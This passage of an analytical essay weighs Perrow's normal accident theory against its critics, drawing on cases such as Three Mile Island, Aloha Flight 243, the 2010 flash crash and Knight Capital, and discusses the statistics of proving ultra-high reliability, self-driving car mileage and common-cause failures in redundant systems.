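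Amazon kept the protections and set out to correct them. It switched off the directory automation worldwide until it could fix the race, and it decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit is also a protection, so it too can create new ways to fail. If many servers really have broken, it may keep some of them in service. But it works the same way whether health checks are failing because of late network settings or for a reason that no one at Amazon has thought of.

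## Whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable

After each of these outages and crashes, engineers found out what had gone wrong and changed something. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that in some systems such fixes would never make accidents very rare. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he called an accident "normal" if the way a system is put together makes it inevitable, even if it isn't common. Careful people can delay such accidents but not rule them out.

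Perrow's argument has five steps:

1. In some systems, small failures combine in ways that the people in charge cannot understand at the time. Perrow calls this property interactive complexity.
2. In some of these systems, one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. This is tight coupling.
3. Extra safety devices don't solve the problem, because they add parts and therefore more interactions.
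4. Better management doesn't solve it either. Complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both.
5. Systems with both properties will therefore have accidents that nobody can design out.

Critics have attacked every step. They have also attacked the example on which Perrow built the theory.

### Three Mile Island and its forerunner

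On 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds later, according to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, a study of the lessons of both disasters. The fuel still gave off a great deal of heat and needed cooling water. A relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure should then have closed, but it stuck open and let water escape.

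Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes what the operators could see. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had been signalled to close, not that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, which was rising even as the core lost water. Letting that tank fill completely can damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About 32 minutes into the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, sensors above the core went past their maximum of 700°F, and the operators concluded the sensors were broken. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. About half of the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped.

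In Perrow's view, nobody could have prevented this accident. At every plant, valves stick, indicator lights give false readings and people leave equipment in the wrong position, and these faults almost always do no harm. Here the combination of faults was dangerous, and the operators could not recognise it until the accident was over.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disagrees. His *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in passing on information. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, and the operators there made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. Luckily, the reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity, and they found the stuck valve in time. An engineer who investigated wrote a memo urging the company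 to warn its other customers, but the memo went from office to office for more than a year. A colleague who asked the manager responsible about it at the water cooler could not tell what the answer meant. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* and found that the nuclear regulator had long known of many of the deficiencies.

Perrow also tells the story of the memo but draws the opposite conclusion. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and one of them stands out only in hindsight. Some of the manufacturer's experts also feared that the memo's advice would cause the very overfilling that operators were trying to avoid. Their concern had some merit, because the company told its customers after the accident to keep the emergency pumps running, and a few months later those instructions proved dangerous at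 another plant. The company then largely returned to its old instructions.

Hopkins has the better case here. The Davis-Besse incident stood out among the 2,000 reports because it followed most of the same sequence as the later accident, and several engineers had recognised it as a warning. Of the three meanings of "unforeseen", Three Mile Island largely fits the one in which warnings were discounted. Perrow's theory is harder to defend when its best-known example had very nearly happened before. But Perrow is still right about the control room, where the operators, and at first the experts who came to help, could not work out what the reactor was doing.

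### Which systems are complex?

Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a crisis in the sociology department will not immediately disrupt physics. An assembly line is simple but tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts everything. Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected normal accidents in them.

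In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the concepts are too poorly defined to tell which accidents the theory covers. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) compare the chart with actual safety records. Airliners have a very low accident rate, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing are in the safer parts of the chart, but mines have always been dangerous, and so are many oil refineries and chemical plants.

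One problem with Perrow's chart is that it ranks industries by how their parts interact and ignores what in them could cause harm. Perrow says bakeries are safe because their processes are simple. Leveson and colleagues reply that even a very complex bakery would not explode like a refinery, because it does not contain the same energy or poisons.

A deeper problem, which Perrow admitted in the book, is that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from how often it had accidents. If he did, the chart was bound to fit. To avoid this, someone would have to measure the complexity and coupling of particular designs before looking at their accident records.

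John Downer, a sociologist who defends the theory, replies in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that a normal accident is an ideal type, which people can find useful while disagreeing about particular cases. Perrow never claimed that most accidents were normal, and he excluded *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl. The defence is fair, but outsiders will struggle to test the theory if its supporters cannot agree on its examples. Perrow's book treats a series of accidents with the cargo doors of the DC-10 airliner as normal, but Downer says they were not, because a single faulty latch caused them.

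### Can an organisation beat tight coupling?

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, particularly American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and others later found five habits in such organisations. People worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch day-to-day operations closely, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most decide in a crisis, whatever their rank.

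Aircraft carriers that launch and land jets on crowded decks without disaster do not prove that good management is enough to prevent accidents. Researchers who study only organisations with good records cannot tell which habits produced those records, because organisations with bad records may have the same habits. The standard for inclusion is also loose. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that almost any hazardous business would pass, since it could have an accident at any second of the day. They prefer to compare accidents per flight or per landing, and by that measure carrier landings do relatively badly. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins argues that normal accident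 theory fails to explain any real accident, and that nobody can identify a high-reliability organisation on which to test the rival theory.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that the Berkeley group's examples were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes harm. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send planes elsewhere. These systems are safe partly because people designed slack into them. That supports Perrow's claim that tight coupling is dangerous, but undermines the idea that a hazardous industry cannot avoid it.

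Perrow's own figures for reactors support this criticism. At Three Mile Island the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water, while other manufacturers' designs allowed 15 or 30 minutes. All of these plants used nuclear fission, so the difference in how long operators had to think came from the designers' choices. The tighter design had a commercial advantage, because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. After the accident the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, gave up this advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

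It is easier to design slack into a system than knowledge. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". This is not true of people working with most new technology. Dulac and colleagues contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle programme. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including some with a backup, and over 3,000 of them had waivers that allowed flights to go ahead with possible problems unresolved. The habits of an aircraft carrier crew are probably worth copying at NASA, but the crew's record is poor evidence of how well those habits would work there.

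### Do safety devices make things worse?

Safety features and backups have sometimes caused problems. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one had errors. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. At Three Mile Island, staff did not trust the backup cooling system because it might leak radioactive water, so they released radioactive gas instead.

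Backups also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that people may take less care when they know someone else is checking, and that managers may use the extra protection as a reason to run the system harder. Leveson and colleagues see something similar in the decision to launch *Challenger*. The booster's joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed, which gave managers the confidence to fly in the cold, but the cold affected both rings.

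Examples aren't enough to establish Perrow's third step, though, because it requires that every way of improving safety add complexity. Leveson and colleagues argue that he concluded this after considering almost nothing but redundancy. An engineer can often replace a poisonous material with a harmless one, remove an unnecessary connection, or make plugs that fit only the right sockets. Each of these makes the system safer without complicating it, and some make it simpler.

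Leveson and colleagues trace the emphasis on redundancy to a confusion of reliability with safety, which they find on both sides of the debate. Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure, and the Berkeley group assumes that if every person and part performs reliably, there will be no accident. Neither view easily accounts for accidents like the one at the English reactor, where no part had failed. Having at least three people on a carrier control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft can catch one person's slip, but redundancy can't catch a mistake in the design. Someone who attributes accidents to failed parts will naturally add redundancy, and if that doesn't work well, may conclude that nothing else will.

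This objection seems logically right to me, but simpler designs are often less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, so companies will keep building complicated ones. Perrow's step is therefore better as a description of what usually happens than as a law about what must happen.

### Rules or judgement in an emergency

The Berkeley group observed that the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, although a strict chain of command governs everything else. Weick argued that a shared culture makes this possible, because people trained to think alike can act separately and still coordinate. If he is right, an organisation could have both central control and freedom to act.

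Leveson and colleagues accept the example but think it is a special case. Front-line judgement works when one action is always safe and everyone knows what it is. Calling off a carrier landing is nearly always safe because there is little air traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing for good reasons can climb towards an aircraft taking off from another runway, and the crew lacks the information to rule that out. The remedy is to change the procedures or the runways for the whole airport.

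At Three Mile Island there was no such action. The operators relied on their own judgement about the pumps and were wrong. The manufacturer then replaced that judgement with a rule, which was wrong for another plant. Perrow overstates his case if he means that no organisation can combine the two styles, but neither style supplies the missing information when a reactor's state is unclear.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

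In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined a case that should have favoured the optimists, the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. The military had spent heavily on safety and had strict discipline, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. But the records he used described many narrow escapes.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, actually a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

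Another case involved the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber with hydrogen bombs circling nearby so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan argued that a nuclear explosion could have destroyed the base and the bomber together and looked exactly like the start of a Soviet attack, so a measure meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one.

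Leveson and colleagues observe that the same stories can support either theory, since each is evidence both that something went badly wrong and that something else prevented a worse outcome. One way to judge between the theories is to examine what prevented it. At Thule, the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion in the fire, as engineers had intended, which supports the optimists. At Volk Field, a man in a car intervened, which nobody had planned. An organisation that often depends on unplanned rescues has less protection than its clean record suggests.

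### "Inevitable" without a rate

If a system has a constant 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the probability of at least one accident in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the annual chance is one in a million, it takes a million years to reach the same probability. An accident is inevitable in both cases, in the sense that its probability approaches 100% over time, but only the 1% annual chance is a reason not to build the system.

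Even this weak kind of inevitability needs the yearly risk to stay above some minimum. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having an accident is only about 2%. So an accident isn't inevitable if a safety programme keeps reducing the risk quickly enough, although few real programmes do. Perrow's argument that safety devices add complexity is a reason to expect the risk to stop falling at some point, but it doesn't establish at what level.

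In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the American nuclear industry to date, and he expected about sixteen more in the next five years. The plants then running or about to open would accumulate about 400 reactor-years in that time, so his forecast amounted to one event every 25 reactor-years. No American power reactor has melted its core since, but the forecast is hard to judge because "near accident" can cover many kinds of event.

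The missing accident rate matters most for Perrow's advice that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Someone could accept all five steps of his argument and still disagree, because the decision also depends on how often the accidents happen, how much harm they do, and what people would use instead. Dulac and colleagues call Perrow's conclusion "overly pessimistic" because people can reduce a risk by giving up some performance without abandoning the technology. Hopkins says that the theory has very limited relevance to policy. I think he goes too far, because advice to prefer simple and loosely coupled designs is useful even without a rate, though a ban needs more support.

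### Accidents from reasonable beliefs

Downer argues that the failure of a single part is not always preventable, even in a simple system, although Perrow and his critics mostly agree that it is.

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of the cabin's roof and walls tore away. The pilots managed to land, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and killed, and 65 people were injured.

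Boeing had designed the 737 to prevent this. Straps divided the aluminium skin into panels ten inches square. A growing crack was supposed to turn when it met a strap, opening a small flap that would let the air out harmlessly. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack long before it reached that length. In tests, engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as expected. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they had designed it for, and found no major cracks.

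The test fuselage had been new, dry and properly glued. The aircraft in Hawaii had made fewer than 90,000 flights, but it was 19 years old, it had always operated in warm, salty air, and a flaw in early production had left gaps between its layers of metal. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at one rivet hole after another along a row, then suddenly joined into a single crack that ran straight past the straps.

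Downer's general argument is that no test can reproduce everything that will happen to a machine in use, so engineers have to decide what to leave out. They base those decisions on what they already believe, for instance that the number of flights matters more than the age of the metal. Such a belief can be well supported and still be false. Tests that depend on a false belief will not expose it, so the first sign of the error may be an accident. Downer calls this an epistemic (knowledge-related) accident, and it can happen even when the system is simple and the engineers are careful.

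The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Flight 243, however, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. It also found that Boeing had proposed inspecting all the joints of this type, but that the aviation regulator had required airlines to inspect only some of them. So people knew of trouble in the joints, even if they did not know how suddenly the cracks could link up. The accident is a good example of a reasonable belief that proved false, but it may well have been preventable. Downer replies that his argument would hold without Aloha, because if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and wrong beliefs sometimes cause accidents, then epistemic accidents must exist. That is hard to deny, but like Perrow's conclusion, it includes no estimate of how often such accidents happen.

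### What each theory says we can learn

Downer's comparison of the two kinds of accident leads to different advice about what to do afterwards.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| What surprises people | A rare combination of ordinary failures | A well-supported belief turns out to be false |
| Where to expect it | Complex, tightly coupled systems | New designs, materials and conditions |
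| Will the same accident happen again? | Very unlikely | Likely, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little, except that such combinations occur | Something new about how the world works |

The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, fits the right-hand column well. Metal fatigue brought one down in January 1954, and the wreck sank before investigators could learn why. Another broke up less than four months later from the same cause. Investigators then recovered the wreckage and found that stress had concentrated at the corners of openings in the fuselage. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Engineers also revised their ideas about cracks and inspections after Aloha, and Downer reports no similar accident in the following two decades.

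The left-hand column fits its main example, Three Mile Island, less well. The stuck valve, the misleading pressuriser reading and the operators' response had all occurred at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, although Downer writes that a plant like Three Mile Island could run for ten thousand years without repeating the same accident. The industry also learned specific lessons, such as shutting down the reactor when the turbine stops. The exact sequence of a normal accident may never recur, but that is true of any sequence described in enough detail, and engineers need a description general enough to act on.

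Perrow's and Downer's theories also differ on new materials. Perrow says the exotic materials in modern aircraft have made flying safer, while Downer considers novelty itself a danger, since engineers know far less about how a new composite ages than about how aluminium does. If Downer is right, much of a mature technology's safety comes from what engineers learned from past accidents, and a better design may have to go through accidents of its own before it becomes as safe. Downer has also written about what this implies for redundancy and for claims about airliner reliability.

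### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Share trading is a useful test of Perrow's chart, because his 1984 book did not cover it, so he could not have adjusted the original chart to fit. Computer programs now do much of the trading. They monitor one another's orders and can react within millionths of a second, which makes the markets among the most tightly coupled systems people have built.

On 6 May 2010, American markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses the regulators' reports to reconstruct what happened. An investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, whose price followed an index of large American companies. Other programs treated the selling as a sign that the price would fall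 further, and sold too. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange's computers had fallen behind. Its direct data feed was late by less than a hundredth of a second on average, but its public feed was more than 20 seconds late for several shares.

Many trading firms compare the two feeds to check that their data are correct. When the feeds disagreed, their programs stopped trading, as a careful firm would want, but the loss of so many buyers at once made prices fall faster. Another common safeguard, the stop-loss order, sells automatically once a price drops to a set level. It can also speed up a fall, because each sale lowers the price and may trigger the next order. The regulators did not think the data checks had played a dominant part. Later researchers disagreed, and Min and Borch side with them.

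Perrow's first three steps describe this well. Nobody expected these programs to combine as they did, people had no time to intervene, and safety measures worsened the crash. However, a safety measure also ended it. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded stopped all trading in them for five seconds, and prices then recovered. The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling, whereas pauses by individual firms removed buyers while the selling continued. The effect of a safety device therefore depended on where it acted, so the rule that "safety devices add complexity" is too crude to distinguish the helpful pause from the harmful ones.

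Markets also provide an accident rate, which Perrow's theory lacks. Min and Borch cite studies estimating that about fourteen small flash crashes occur every trading day. If these count as normal accidents, such accidents can be frequent and similar enough to study statistically, contrary to Downer's view that they are unrepeatable coincidences. Most of these crashes do little damage, though, so accidents need not be catastrophic even if they are inevitable.

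The case of Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, is more mixed. On 1 August 2012, some of its old, unused code started running again and sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes and soon had to sell itself to a competitor. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. This was a clear management failure of the kind Hopkins describes. But when the staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, and the old code started running on those as well. They misread the situation much as the operators at Three Mile Island had. Better controls would very likely have prevented the first mistake, but once it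 had happened, the system's complexity and speed made it ruinous.

### Inside a careful trading firm

Min and Borch wanted to know whether the habits of high-reliability organisations would help. With colleagues, they carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also studied in more depth Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades using machine-learning software that devises its own strategies. They interviewed 18 people there, some several times, visited three times, and read 324 pages of internal documents.

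In February 2017 the firm lost its fast connection to Chicago. The network company had laid two cables across the Atlantic, far enough apart that one accident was not supposed to cut both, but a ship dragging its anchor did. The trading software ran on a computer next to the exchange and kept working normally, but the staff in London could no longer watch it closely. They decided that their slower way of monitoring it was not good enough and shut down trading within 30 minutes of noticing the problem. Afterwards they checked every order and reviewed their response. The following year the firm paid lawyers to take it through an imaginary disaster and a mock legal case about it. To make the disaster possible, the staff had to assume that some of the software's usual limits were switched off.

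Min and Borch conclude that these habits are worth spreading but cannot make the market safe alone, because many prudent firms withdrawing together can cause a crash. They also suggest changing the rules for market makers, which receive benefits from an exchange in return for standing ready to buy and sell. The London Stock Exchange required those trading derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. An exchange in Amsterdam excused them during periods of extreme volatility, when they are most needed.

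The evidence for the two halves of this conclusion differs in strength. The danger of simultaneous withdrawal has a plausible mechanism and at least one large, if disputed, example. The evidence that careful habits help comes mainly from one unusually committed firm, which agreed to be named and wanted to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch checked what the staff told them against documents and their own observations, so they have good grounds to believe the firm was careful. But they did not compare its losses with those of less careful firms, so they could not show that care reduced losses.

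The Tyler Capital outage also provides some concrete evidence for comparing these theories with the control of AI. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, argued in 2018 that high-reliability organisations depend on people who can step in during an operation, and that a fully autonomous system has none. At Tyler Capital people could step in, and they followed a procedure they had prepared. They still took up to half an hour, during which a program that trades in fractions of a second continued without close supervision. Knight Capital had suffered ruinous losses in 45 minutes. However, the outage tested only the supervision. The learning software made no known mistake that day, so there is little evidence of how anyone would have recognised one.

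## Putting a number on failures that have not been seen

Perrow and Downer both expect certain accidents to happen but do not estimate how often. Regulators need an estimate. Civil aviation rules, for example, require that any catastrophic failure on an airliner occur less than once in a billion flying hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

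The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of one such failure, and every aircraft has many critical systems. They ask whether anyone could ever show that complex software meets the requirement.

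### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has a constant failure rate of *r* per hour and has run for *n* hours without failing. The chance of a clean run that long is e^(−*rn*). If the true rate is 1/*n*, the chance is 37%, so a clean run would not be surprising. If the true rate is 3/*n*, the chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. Statisticians therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*, and call this the rule of three.

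A thousand hours without a failure rule out only failure rates higher than about one every 333 hours. To show that a rate is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would cut that to about 340 years, provided they are identical and run in realistic conditions.

The "95% confidence" describes the method: a machine whose true rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular machine is good enough. To get that, someone has to say how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who considers all rates equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior:

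1. After *t* clean hours, each rate *r* becomes less plausible in proportion to e^(−*rt*), the chance that a machine with that rate would have lasted so long. Scaled so that the total is 1, the new weight is *t*e^(−*rt*).
2. A machine with rate *r* has a chance e^(−*rs*) of lasting *s* more hours.
3. Averaging that chance over all rates, using the new weights, gives *t*/(*t* + *s*).

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should give the machine a 91% chance of lasting another hundred hours, a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The machine must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

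Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume such ignorance about a new autopilot. They therefore considered an observer who has some faith in the developers and wants an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. To finish with a 50% belief that it will last that long, the observer has to start with 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

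Such a belief also needs evidence, and the obvious source is the developers' record. If a method of writing software has met its target in all *n* earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, so there is a one in twelve chance that the next product will miss its target.

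Finding and fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

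Even an excellent service record can be misleading. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until January 1990, when an AT&T breakdown lasted nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed over 180 years.

Regulators have responded to this problem in two ways. The guidance for airliner software calls for good practice and documentation but sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could measure them well enough. *Design for validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can check rigorously, quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320 software it had certified. British nuclear guidelines instead limited the claim, so an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in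 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that length is feasible. Other equipment then has to provide the rest of the plant's safety.

### Counting miles for self-driving cars

This kind of statistics works better for cars than for airliners, because cars crash more often and companies can run many of them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least that safe, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.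 A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Answering other questions takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 11 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, and 8.8 billion to measure the death rate to within 20%. Their hundred cars would need 400 to 500 years to drive that far. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what testing could prove before the cars went into public use, whereas Jones assumes that the public would let 100,000 of them onto the roads before anyone had shown that they were safe.

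Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crashes alongside the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
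|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for differences this large. But at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly fail the test, which requires about 275 million miles. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

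That could change before the cars have driven 11 billion miles, because a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within a few years.

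TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark. Such disagreements can arise when sources compare different crashes, roads and drivers. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, writing on the same mailing list as Jones, warns that human crash rates vary a great deal and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison.

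Koopman's more basic objection, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), is that every software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate the experience gained before it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them up would leave too little data for each. Both have a point. A company that is still improving its car can't easily accumulate many miles on one unchanged version. Waymo relies on a separate internal review for the safety of each new version, so confidence in the latest update depends partly on trust in that review.

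Lorenzo Strigini, whose reply Jones quotes, agrees that nothing stays constant as the calculation requires. He still finds it useful to ask whether a claim would hold in the best possible conditions. If a company's mileage would not be enough to support the claim even with no updates and unchanging roads, it is certainly not enough with updates and changing roads.

### The danger of multiplying small probabilities

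Since nobody can test an aircraft system for three billion hours, engineers usually test its parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If two parts fail independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can calculate this without observing a double failure. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy matters to regulators as much for this calculation as for the protection it provides, because it lets engineers claim reliability far beyond what a laboratory could measure.

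Everything depends on the word "independent". Take two parts that each fail with a probability of 0.001, and suppose that a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both parts:

- both fail for the shared reason: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001
- both fail separately: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.0000008

The pair fails about 0.0001 of the time. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 gives 0.000001, which is a hundred times too low. Adding a third part with the same weakness would hardly help. Testing the parts separately would not reveal the mistake, because each fails 0.001 of the time whether or not it shares a cause with the other. To measure the fraction of failures that are shared, engineers would have to run the parts together and wait for double failures, which are so rare that the test would take thousands of years.

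On 24 June 1982, British Airways Flight 9, a Boeing 747, was at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged its engines and all four stopped within minutes. The crew glided down and prepared to land on the sea, but the engines restarted in clearer air and the aircraft landed safely in Jakarta. Downer reports that the industry had thought a failure of all four engines so improbable that it trained pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

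If each engine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, multiplication would put the chance of losing all four at one in 10,000 trillion. That number could be perfectly right about worn bearings and broken blades. But four engines on one aircraft breathe the same air, and nobody had put ash into the calculation. Downer describes other kinds of hidden connection:

| What engineers had duplicated | What the copies had in common |
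|---|---|
| The guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 | The same software, which shut both copies down milliseconds apart |
| The three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner | The same maintenance staff, who left the seals off all three oil lines |
| The three hydraulic systems of a DC-10, lost in 1989 | Pipes within reach of fragments from an exploding engine |

The DC-10 shows that redundant copies must be independent of everything nearby as well as of each other. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Real engines are far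 more reliable, but Boeing made the same kind of argument for giving its 777 two engines.

### Different programs, same mistakes

One remedy for shared weaknesses is design diversity, in which different teams build the duplicate parts in different ways. It appeals particularly to software engineers because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification and without collaborating. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were reliable, and several never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

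The programs failed together even though the programmers had not copied from one another. The year before, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how this can happen. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and any team is more likely to get those wrong. Suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that none fails on the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.001 of all inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the hard inputs, which is 0.0001 of all inputs. Assuming independence would give 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, which is too low by the same factor of a hundred as before, although the teams shared no bug and no information.

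If *d* is the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, the chance that two independently written programs both fail is the average of *d*² over all inputs, which equals the variance of *d* plus the square of its average. The pair is as reliable as multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities would predict only if every input is equally difficult.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that the teams' choice of methods affects how often their programs fail together. If programs written with one method tend to fail on some inputs and programs written with another tend to fail on different ones, a pair with one of each can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A navigator who checks a satellite position against landmarks relies on this, since whatever blocks a satellite signal seldom hides a lighthouse. But Downer points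 out that engineers have to decide what counts as different, and that one storm may affect even very different instruments.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and find clear evidence that diversity still makes systems more reliable than a single version. But it is a mistake for a safety calculation to assume that the system's failure rate is the product of the two versions' failure rates.

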